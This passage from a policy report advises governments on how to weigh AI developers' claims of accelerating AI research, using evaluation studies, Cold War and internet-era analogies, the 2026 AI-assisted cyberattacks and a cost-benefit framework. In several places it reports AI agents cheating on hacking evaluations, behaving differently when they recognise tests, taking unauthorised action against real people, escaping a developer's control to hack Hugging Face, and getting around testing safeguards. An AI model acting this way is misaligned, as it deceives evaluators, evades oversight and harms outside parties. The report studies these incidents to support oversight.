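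METR added longer tasks in the 2026 update, but it cannot do this indefinitely. Timing one person on each of 20 three-month projects would mean paying for five years of skilled work, and those tasks might also be too easy for the latest models by the time the projects were finished. METR now describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

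### Research questions without a known answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct independent test of AI as a researcher, and the panel proposed earlier for judging OpenAI's 2028 target is based on it. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

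Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and full internet access. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets, dropped them too early and switched to less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

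To check whether the software that ran the agents was at fault, the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent overspent instead, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, but it showed most of the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Some of the study's leaders are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely, as they disclose. However, the team published the reviews and much of the agents' output, and even a collaborator who wasn't a sceptic could have predicted the result. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. At those odds, two independent attempts would both fail about half the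 time. The scores alone should therefore not have changed many minds, and the detailed account of how the agents failed is more informative.

Other studies have found a similar weakness in judgement. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but the models' rankings were not demonstrably better than running whichever experiment they had written down first. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and about good enough for a workshop, which is less demanding than a main conference.

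AI graders can be too generous, however. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) also reports papers that are close to workshop standard and improve with each generation of models, but it relies on an automated reviewer. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and one external AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Acceptance by human reviewers can also mislead if a developer reports only its successes. If each AI-written paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer that submitted ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

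Agents have already beaten human experts on research tasks that a computer can score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. It is unclear whether these tasks or those that need judgement matter more for AI progress. If developers can get most of their gains by improving measurable scores, agents' weak judgement may not slow progress much. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is the main reason not to treat their result as a refutation of the companies' claims.

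The result may also be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed both the research test and every attempt at Zero Energy, but its successors solved that range in every completed run. Judgement may improve more slowly than hacking because it is harder to train, but a score of 1 out of 6 in summer 2026 is a poor basis for predicting what models will be able to do in 2028. Governments could repeat the test cheaply. At the study's rate, ten new questions every six months would cost about $60,000 a year in model use, less than 1% of the American centre's budget. The computing for experiments and the experts' time would cost more.

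### How tests can mislead

A test can make a model look weaker than it is. Agents often do better with more computing power, better tools or more attempts, and testers on a tight budget may stop too soon. In summer 2026 AISI showed that raising the usual limits on computing changed both how capable agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A government should therefore publish the computing limit with every result, and test at several limits to see whether the score is still rising as the limit goes up.

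It can also make a model look stronger. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so testers have to read what an agent did before they trust its score. Models may also have seen the questions in training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is trying to avoid this with a platform that grades models on data available nowhere else, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

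Even a test with secret questions stops being useful once models can answer all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two of Irregular's three groups of shorter tasks, where its predecessor had scored 94% and 85%. Zero Energy remained useful for one round of testing.

Models increasingly recognise tests, as METR reported in November 2026, and may behave differently when they do.

Powerful agents are also risky to test. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened its security. A government that wants to run its own tests needs to design them well and run them in a secure laboratory.

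The most serious limit on these tests is that testers usually cannot get access to the models that matter for judging developers' claims. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the public version's ability to do frontier AI research, so a test would have measured the restriction along with the model. Even without such restrictions, internal models may be months ahead of public ones. If time horizons double every three and a half months, a model that is seven months ahead has four times the horizon. A government should therefore say which model it tested and when. It could also ask developers to give its institute access to each new model on the same day as their own researchers.

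## How governments have handled such claims

Governments had to judge claims from sources with a stake in the outcome long before AI companies existed. An adviser can compare three past cases with the AI warnings of 2026 by asking who made the claim, what they stood to gain, what independent evidence the government had, and what followed.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and announced the test. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country had "organized the mass production" of such missiles, which was largely bluff. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

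*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird that the CIA published, describes who benefited from this belief. It made Khrushchev look stronger than he was. The US Air Force expected a bigger Soviet threat to bring it a bigger share of the defence budget. Politicians who opposed President Eisenhower could accuse him of neglecting the country's defences. Even the CIA, which had less to gain, accepted in an internal paper of June 1959 that mass production had begun.

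The little independent evidence suggested a smaller Soviet missile programme than claimed. A panel of experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but by late August it had carried out only 15. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force replied that spy planes had not covered most of the country. It had also withheld its list of suspected sites until the working group's parent committee formally asked for it.

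Satellites settled the matter. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights combined. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reproduces the September 1961 intelligence estimate, which took the new evidence into account. The table compares the 1961 estimate with the one from early 1960 and with the true number of launchers.

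| | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies, early 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, early 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The Air Force's forecasts for 1963 were by far the worst. But its first figure for 1961 fell within the other agencies' range, and all of these figures were at least 35 times too high. Officials who had discounted the Air Force would still have been badly wrong, because all the agencies were guessing from the same few facts. Better evidence did not lower every estimate. It confirmed the analysts' earlier view that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

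Meanwhile, the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen weapons programmes at once. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council had to decide whether AI research deserved more money. It was receiving a growing number of applications from researchers, who thought their field promising. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outside opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) approved of using computers to automate factories and to study the brain, but dismissed most research into AI for its own sake. British funding for the field fell afterwards.

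Lighthill had no grants at stake, but he was less independent than he appeared. A reviewer with no ties to the people under review may still know what the client hopes to hear. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) found that the council had steered Lighthill before he wrote. According to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025), the council was concerned about costs and gave him quite a strong steer about what it expected him to find.

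John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford University, also noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and named many researchers but no specific papers. Readers therefore could not check which results Lighthill had found inadequate. McCarthy had an interest too, since the report threatened his field's reputation, but anyone can verify this objection by looking at the report.

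Lighthill's report was a weak basis for cutting a field's funding. He himself described it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He hoped it would help council members prepare to study specialists' reports, which was a sensible use for it.

Lighthill may well have been right about the programs of his day, but the council could not infer from this how fast AI would improve if researchers had more money. Cutting the funding also made his pessimism harder to test, because slow progress afterwards could have resulted from the cuts. A government would face the same problem if it restricted AI research today and then cited slower progress as proof that the developers had exaggerated.

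### Internet traffic that doubled every hundred days

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues), a report on the internet's effect on the economy. Its introduction stated as fact that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later, the report attributed the figure to UUNET, one of the largest companies carrying the traffic. The Associated Press reported the company's estimate as something "the government said", although nobody in the government had measured the traffic. The department also admitted in the introduction that reliable statistics were hard to find.

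The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko later traced the figure further back. In an email that Coluccio (2010) reproduces in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, he explains that the department had relied on a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited the claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Companies that built networks had much to gain from the claim, because investors could expect large profits if demand was about to outrun supply. In 2000, the head of Level 3 Communications used a similar figure to make that case to financial analysts.

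The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, had briefly been true. Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic grew about that fast during 1995 and 1996, then went back to roughly doubling each year.

Without seeing any company's records, Odlyzko showed that the claim was impossible. Traffic that doubled every three months would grow 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold in six years. American internet backbones carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so by the end of 2000 they would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month. Spread over 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits per second for each person, day and night. Most users had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

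Comparing a company's statements with one another was just as useful. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, noticed that an executive at WorldCom, which owned UUNET, had said that internet revenue was doubling each year while the capacity of UUNET's links grew tenfold. Both could be true only if the price of capacity had fallen by about four-fifths, but UUNET's prices had not fallen recently.

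Many engineers at large networks already knew that the story about internet traffic growth was false. Odlyzko's *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* reports that they kept quiet partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the story helped them win bigger budgets. One company feared that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers. AT&T's internet business told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year, unaware that Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T's own laboratory had estimated that it was only doubling. The correction therefore came from someone inside the industry who had published his data and reasoning.

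The department could have called a few of these engineers, but it was writing about the promise of electronic commerce, and the figure suited its story. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) recounts Odlyzko's later estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere. The sentence in the government report lent official authority to the belief behind this spending, though it did not cause all of it.

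### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident helped turn self-improving AI from a speculative worry into a subject for heads of government. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident, so officials did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. It was good evidence that AI agents can be hard to control, but it provided much less evidence about the separate claim that AI was speeding up AI research.

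Twenty-one national leaders and ministers and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). As evidence, they said that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They also said that "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. These warnings therefore came partly from developers, and the leaders reported them as warnings rather than adopting them as findings.

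The signatories asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international body that could set standards and verify compliance. They did not endorse a date for automated AI research or an estimate of its speed. The incidents would justify most of these measures even if every executive's forecast turned out to be wrong. But if "deployment" means public release, companies could still use untested models for their own research.

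Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, so both countries with the leading developers were missing. Most signatories would lose little if frontier development slowed, so they have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted the signatories to go further. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, and opposed shielding them from legal liability in return for oversight.

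Two days after the leaders' statement, Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman said people could lose control of the future to AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, replied, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Britain's own institute had tested what models could do but had not published a measurement of how much AI was speeding up research, so on that question he was relying mostly on the companies' claims.

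Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to create new global rules. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques and urged countries to support open-source models, which China favours. Either position could be right, but each suited the speaker's country, so officials from other countries should allow for the interests of governments as well as companies.

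Amodei and Altman also proposed that inspectors visit their companies to test the safety of their systems, according to Brakel. Governments could learn far more from such visits than from another speech. They would also learn something if a company welcomed inspectors in public but then objected to every practical arrangement.

### The American and Chinese reactions

President Trump's first response was to reject the warnings. On 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called for slower development, he described the risks as a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy". Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ blasts data center opposition* (2026) reports that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump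 says of AI safety fears*. The question is fair because they have a stake in the debate, but they may want regulation because they believe their own warnings.

The administration had its own reasons to hope the warnings were wrong. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could be as much as 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a slowdown could damage the whole economy.

President Trump's position changed within weeks. At the end of September he met AI executives and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The industry would in effect police itself under the accord, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It was to coordinate federal work and consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations, but Trump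 did not explain what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His language had softened considerably since he used the word "hoax", but his opposition to strict rules had hardly changed. An adviser in another country should therefore watch what the task force is allowed to see and do, since its work could give the government evidence that the accord alone does not.

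In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI governance. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called it the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

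The essay is good evidence that senior Chinese officials take the issue seriously. Its warning is also new evidence for the developers' claim if it is based on tests by Chinese laboratories, but it adds little if it is based on American companies' reports.

### What separated the better judgments from the worse

The September 1961 estimate was much better than its predecessors because neither the Air Force nor Khrushchev controlled what the satellites photographed. Eisenhower had approved the satellite programme in February 1958, and none of the first 13 attempts fully succeeded. A government that waits until a claim is urgent to start building ways to check it may have to decide without them.

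The satellites also show when a lack of evidence should count against a claim. Suppose 20 launch sites are scattered at random and satellites have photographed half the area. The chance of missing all 20 is about one in a million, so finding none would practically rule out a force that size. If there were only one site, the chance of missing it would be 50%. Governments see only a small part of AI companies' research, so the fact that they haven't seen it accelerate is weak evidence that it hasn't.

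Some checks need no new access. Odlyzko found the flaw in the traffic claim by working out what else would have to be true, and an adviser can do the same with AI companies' figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive, but METR's central estimate was that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because the researchers compared their work with having no AI at all, while METR compared the pace of improvement with a period when they already had some. A shortage of chips could also explain the difference, but METR did not find one. Anthropic should be able to explain how the two figures fit together.

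Sceptics need the same scrutiny as enthusiasts. The research council's steer to Lighthill was as much a source of bias as the Air Force's budget, and Trump cited no test of AI systems when he called the risks a hoax. It helps to ask what evidence would change a sceptic's mind and whether anyone is collecting it. US intelligence agencies sharply cut their June 1961 estimate of Soviet missiles that September because they kept receiving new evidence.

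These cases cannot show how often such claims are true, because people remember the missile gap and the traffic story for having proved false. Both claims also had some factual basis. The Soviet Union did have a working missile, and internet traffic was growing faster than traffic on any other communications service. The claims were wrong about size or speed, which is also where the developers' claims are most uncertain.

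AI could also be harder to judge than missiles, because a satellite can count existing launchers but no inspection can reveal a system that a company has not yet built. The analysts of 1960 went wrong partly because they did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Forecasts about AI have the same weakness, because developers and governments can still decide how fast to go.

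## The costs of acting too early and too late

After estimating how likely a developer's claim is to be true, an adviser still has to tell the minister whether it is likely enough to act on. That depends on how bad it would be to act on a false claim and how bad it would be not to act on a true one. For example, a 30% chance of rain justifies carrying an umbrella but not cancelling a wedding.

### Acting on a false claim

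The largest cost of acting too early may be delayed benefits. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, but they accept that slowing AI would also slow medical cures and other advances. If a government holds research back for a year because of a danger that never existed, some patients will wait longer for a treatment. Nobody knows who those patients are, so they won't lobby the government, and advisers have to remember to include them when weighing the decision.

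Rules made in a hurry can also favour leading companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government restrain every company except a favourite. Such favouritism can also be unintentional. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US rule-making, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of their submissions. An official with six weeks to write a rule has no time to hire independent experts and will probably borrow definitions from the companies.

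Governments may also spend money on the wrong thing. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion of such ideas among about 80 people from government, industry and research, in which panellists doubted that a secret, state-run project would suit a field that is mostly private and international. Spending on such a project would be wasted if AGI is far off, and may bring the danger closer if AGI is near and dangerous.

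A mistaken belief that AGI is near could also speed up a race between states. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who predicted AGI by 2027 while raising money for an investment fund. Kannegieter argued that leaders who think the next three years will decide which country dominates the world could justify almost anything, from nationalising companies to shutting out foreign researchers. Several of his reasons for doubting the date now look weak, such as his claim that language models cannot reason, but his argument about the harm of a false belief doesn't depend on them. Rival governments cannot see whether a crash programme is based on good evidence, so they may respond to it even if the evidence is poor.

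A false alarm also makes the next warning less credible. If officials tell hospitals and power companies to expect an emergency by spring and nothing happens, they will find it harder to get those organizations' attention the following year. A ministry that assigns 15 of its 20 AI specialists to an emergency that never comes also leaves only five to deal with fraud, biased software and other harm that AI already does.

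### Ignoring a true one

A government that dismisses a true claim loses time to prepare. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is about 16 months away. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, one started now would take effect about eight months after that date. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which figures to report. A minister who became convinced tomorrow might therefore have no legal right to the information needed to decide what to do.

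Testing capacity also takes time to build. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, even though it started with experienced staff and partners. A country without such an institute would first have to recruit similar staff, who can usually earn far more at a frontier developer.

Some defences are slower than the threats they are meant to stop. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence, so a late start does less damage.

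A government that ignores the risk at first may also overreact later. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion wanted agencies to rehearse AI emergencies so that officials would gain experience before a real one. Without that preparation, a minister facing a frightening incident may have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything.

### How much warning governments had of the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

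Hacking is a recent example of how long governments have between a warning about AI and the harm. The UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, published its first assessment of AI's effect on hacking in January 2024. Its May 2025 follow-up, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged that AI would "almost certainly" make attacks more frequent and more intense. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said the timeline was "not years" but months.

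The warnings seemed premature at first. Software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the number being discovered, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, NCSC officials said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

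The increase therefore began about 16 months after the second assessment and three months after the Five Eyes warning. The agency announced it two to three months after it began. The statements do not contradict each other, because the earlier ones covered attacks in general and the later one covered only attacks that used AI. But a government that waited for official confirmation would have started its defences when the attacks were well under way.

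Sixteen months was enough time to do most of what was needed. The NCSC said that organisations could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen by following established good practice, and that none of the weaknesses were new. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited an SQL injection flaw within 90 minutes. Such flaws let an outsider slip commands into a website's database, and programmers have known how to prevent them for more than two decades. The attacks are also easy to detect because the agents try so many things so quickly, but the agency cautioned that stealthier tools may follow (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

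Organisations did not need to believe any forecast about AI to justify installing security updates, because human hackers use the same flaws. Good security practice was therefore an unusually easy decision, but many organisations had ignored the same advice for years, which shows how little a warning achieves by itself. If good practice stops 95% of attacks on organisations that adopt it, but only half do, and attackers target everyone equally, it will stop about 48% of all attacks.

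Other defences needed more time than governments and companies gave them, since training an investigator takes much longer than installing an update. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach. Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) cites a Reuters survey of 16 security firms in which breaches were up by 30% to 100% and some firms were turning victims away. Security firms gain from public alarm, and not all of them said they were struggling. But firms lose money when they turn away paying customers, so the shortage is easier to believe than a sales forecast would be.

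The UK government also started late on its larger measures. In November it announced £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. It was still only planning to consult on whether software companies should be liable for insecure products. These measures may be good, but none could have been fully in place when the attacks increased.

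Haste also caused problems. Johnson reports that US policymakers were looking into outages that appeared to result partly from the mass installation of fixes for flaws that AI had found. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had earlier urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Organisations that have practised testing and installing many updates at once can move quickly with less risk of breaking their own systems.

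The NCSC's forecasts were right about the direction of change but partly wrong about its speed. In May 2025 the agency judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. By November 2026 OpenAI's Astra models could take over AISI's hardest simulated network by themselves, though the test conditions favoured them. The attacks the NCSC saw that autumn were much simpler, so the forecast may still hold for criminals' actual attacks.

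Governments may get less warning of an acceleration in AI research than of hacking, because victims often report hacking, while research can speed up inside a company without anyone outside noticing. Governments also have no well-tested precaution that would stop nearly all of the harm, as installing updates would for hacking.

### When a measure is worth its cost

The comparison between acting and waiting depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the claim is true, the loss *L* if it is true and the government does nothing, the cost *C* of a measure, and the share *e* of the loss that the measure would prevent.

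If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it acts, it pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is better when

*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

A government should act when the probability that the claim is true exceeds the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent. A measure that costs little relative to that loss can be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false.

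Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss would be 100 and that each of two measures would prevent half of it, so *eL* is 50. Requiring developers to report certain figures costs 1, and halting frontier development costs 20. The table uses the two probabilities from the earlier worked example, 23% after the company's announcement and 37.5% after an outside assessment.

| Measure | Cost | Act above | Net benefit at 23% | Net benefit at 37.5% |
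|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | 2% | 10.5 | 17.75 |
| Halt | 20 | 40% | −8.5 | −1.25 |

A 23% chance and a 37.5% chance both justify the reporting duty but not the halt, so two advisers who disagree about which is right can recommend the same thing. They have little reason to argue about the difference until the evidence supports a probability close to 40%.

*L* is easy to overstate. In the example, *p* is the chance that OpenAI will have a system able to carry out three-month research projects. Such a system would not be a disaster in itself, so *L* should be the expected loss if OpenAI has one. If the system had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a loss of 1,000, and otherwise did no harm, *L* would be 100. An adviser who entered 1,000 would be assuming that the system was certain to cause that loss.

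Assuming that a reporting duty prevents half the loss is also generous, because a report prevents nothing until someone acts on it. If the duty prevented only 5 of the 100, the threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. The duty would still narrowly pass at 23%.

Because measures overlap, governments should credit each one only with what it adds to those already in place. If a package of precautions already prevents 20 of the 50, a halt prevents only 30 more, and its threshold rises from 40% to 67%.

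Some measures bring benefits even if the claim is false, and the adviser should subtract these from the cost. Suppose better protection for hospital computers costs 5 and prevents 6 in losses from ordinary hacking. Its net cost is -1, so the government should pay for it whether or not it believes the developers' claim. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion called such steps "no-regrets" actions. Their examples included emergency planning and technical expertise in government. These are useful under many forecasts, but they still cost money, so the adviser should work out how much.

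### Measures that a government can reverse

A measure may cost less if the government can drop it once the claim proves false. Let *C*ₜ be the cost if the claim is true and *C*ᶠ the cost if it is false. The rule becomes

*p* > *C*ᶠ / (*eL* − *C*ₜ + *C*ᶠ)

provided that the measure prevents more than it costs when the claim is true. Suppose the government could discover a false claim early and lift the halt after a quarter of its planned length. The halt would then cost 5 if the claim were false and still 20 if it were true. The threshold falls from 40% to 14%, so the halt would be justified at 23%.

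That result depends on the government actually lifting the halt. Officials rarely get into trouble for keeping a precaution too long, and companies that have adapted to a rule may come to like how it protects them from newcomers. A law that expires unless parliament renews it is more convincing than a promise to review. Even after the halt ends, researchers who moved abroad may not return, and a rival country may keep the lead it gained.

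The formula can also count against a halt. If the claim is true, AI might have produced medical advances unusually quickly, and a halt would delay more of them. If those delays raised the cost of a halt to 35 when the claim is true, and the cost stayed at 20 when it is false, the threshold would be 57%.

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, whereas a government can relax a reporting duty the following year. Chan and colleagues also fear that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. The strength of that argument depends on how quickly such an explosion would proceed, which remains one of the least certain parts of the claim.

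### Evidence worth waiting for

The basic rule assumes a government must act now or not at all, but it can often wait for better evidence. In the halt example, with a probability of 37.5%, suppose a six-month test would be positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Suppose also that acting six months later would prevent a loss of 40 instead of 50.

In 1,000 such situations, the claim would be true in 375, and the test would be positive in 300 of those. The test would also be positive in 125 of the 625 situations where the claim is false. After a positive result, the probability that the claim is true is 300 out of 425, or 71%, which is enough to justify the halt. Halting only after a positive result gives an average net benefit of 3.5 (0.3 × 40 − 0.425 × 20), compared with −1.25 for halting immediately and zero for never halting, so waiting for the test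 is the best choice.

Waiting stops being the best choice if the delay does too much damage. If acting after the test would prevent less than about 28, the government would do better never to impose the halt. If the probability were already 60%, halting at once would bring a net benefit of 10, compared with 8 for waiting. The need for more evidence is also no reason to wait if nobody is doing the research. Anyone who argues for waiting should therefore be able to say which result would change the decision, when it will arrive and how much damage the delay will do.

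An adviser can compare the value of information with the cost of obtaining it. If the test were possible only because of the reporting duty, the duty would produce a benefit of 3.5 at a cost of 1, even if it prevented nothing directly. At a probability of 23%, however, the same test would be worth only 0.6, because it would less often lead the government to act. The duty would then be worth its cost only if it also informed other decisions. A government considering several measures can usually expect it to do so, since the same figures are relevant to all of them.

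### When people disagree about the loss

The size of the loss often matters more than when powerful AI will arrive, though much of the public argument about AI sounds like a dispute over dates. In the next table, the costs remain 1 and 20, and each measure is assumed to prevent half of the loss.

| Loss if the claim is true | Reporting duty: act above | Halt: act above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | Never |
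| 100 | 2% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 4% |

Someone who expects a loss of 20 would oppose the halt even if the claim were certain, because the halt would cost more than it saved. Someone who expects a loss of 1,000 would support it if the claim had a 4% chance of being true. Neither would change their mind if they came to agree more closely on when research will be automated.

Averaging their views would make the result depend mostly on the highest estimate. The average of the three losses is 373, which lowers the threshold for the halt to about 11%. With a large enough *L*, anyone could justify any measure against any danger, however far-fetched, so an adviser should ask how the loss would occur, step by step, and how probable each step is.

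The same scrutiny applies to disasters that a measure might cause. Chan and colleagues point out that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive military lead could tempt its rivals to strike first, and that governments could abuse powers over AI research. If a halt had a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, this would add 20 to its expected loss. Counting extreme outcomes on only one side would bias the comparison.

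A government should also ask how much of the loss it can prevent alone. A halt in a country with no frontier developer might prevent almost none of it. If the loss is 100 and a halt prevents 5% of it, *eL* is 5, so a cost of 20 is too high at any probability. That country might gain more from protecting its hospitals and power grid, or from helping to persuade the countries where the developers are based to act.

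When *L* is in dispute, advisers can help ministers most by showing which measures pass under every serious estimate of it. At 23%, the reporting duty passes in all three rows of the table. The halt passes only in the last row, so a minister should know that choosing it means accepting that row's estimate of *L*.

### The debate over acting on uncertain evidence

The best-known case against treating AI as an emergency is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades as people slowly learned to use it. They distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic risk as a basis for policy and prefer resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever AI turns out to do. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies because that concentrates power and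 makes everyone depend on those companies' defences.

The autumn's cyberattacks support much of this. Ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them, and no government could have kept capable models away from the attackers, who were using cheap open ones. But resilience also takes time to build, and some victims could not find a security firm to help them. Resilience helps less against irreversible harm. The argument about slow adoption also fits automated AI research poorly, because the handful of companies doing that research adopt their own tools unusually quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better tools in those companies would still take years to change the rest of the economy.

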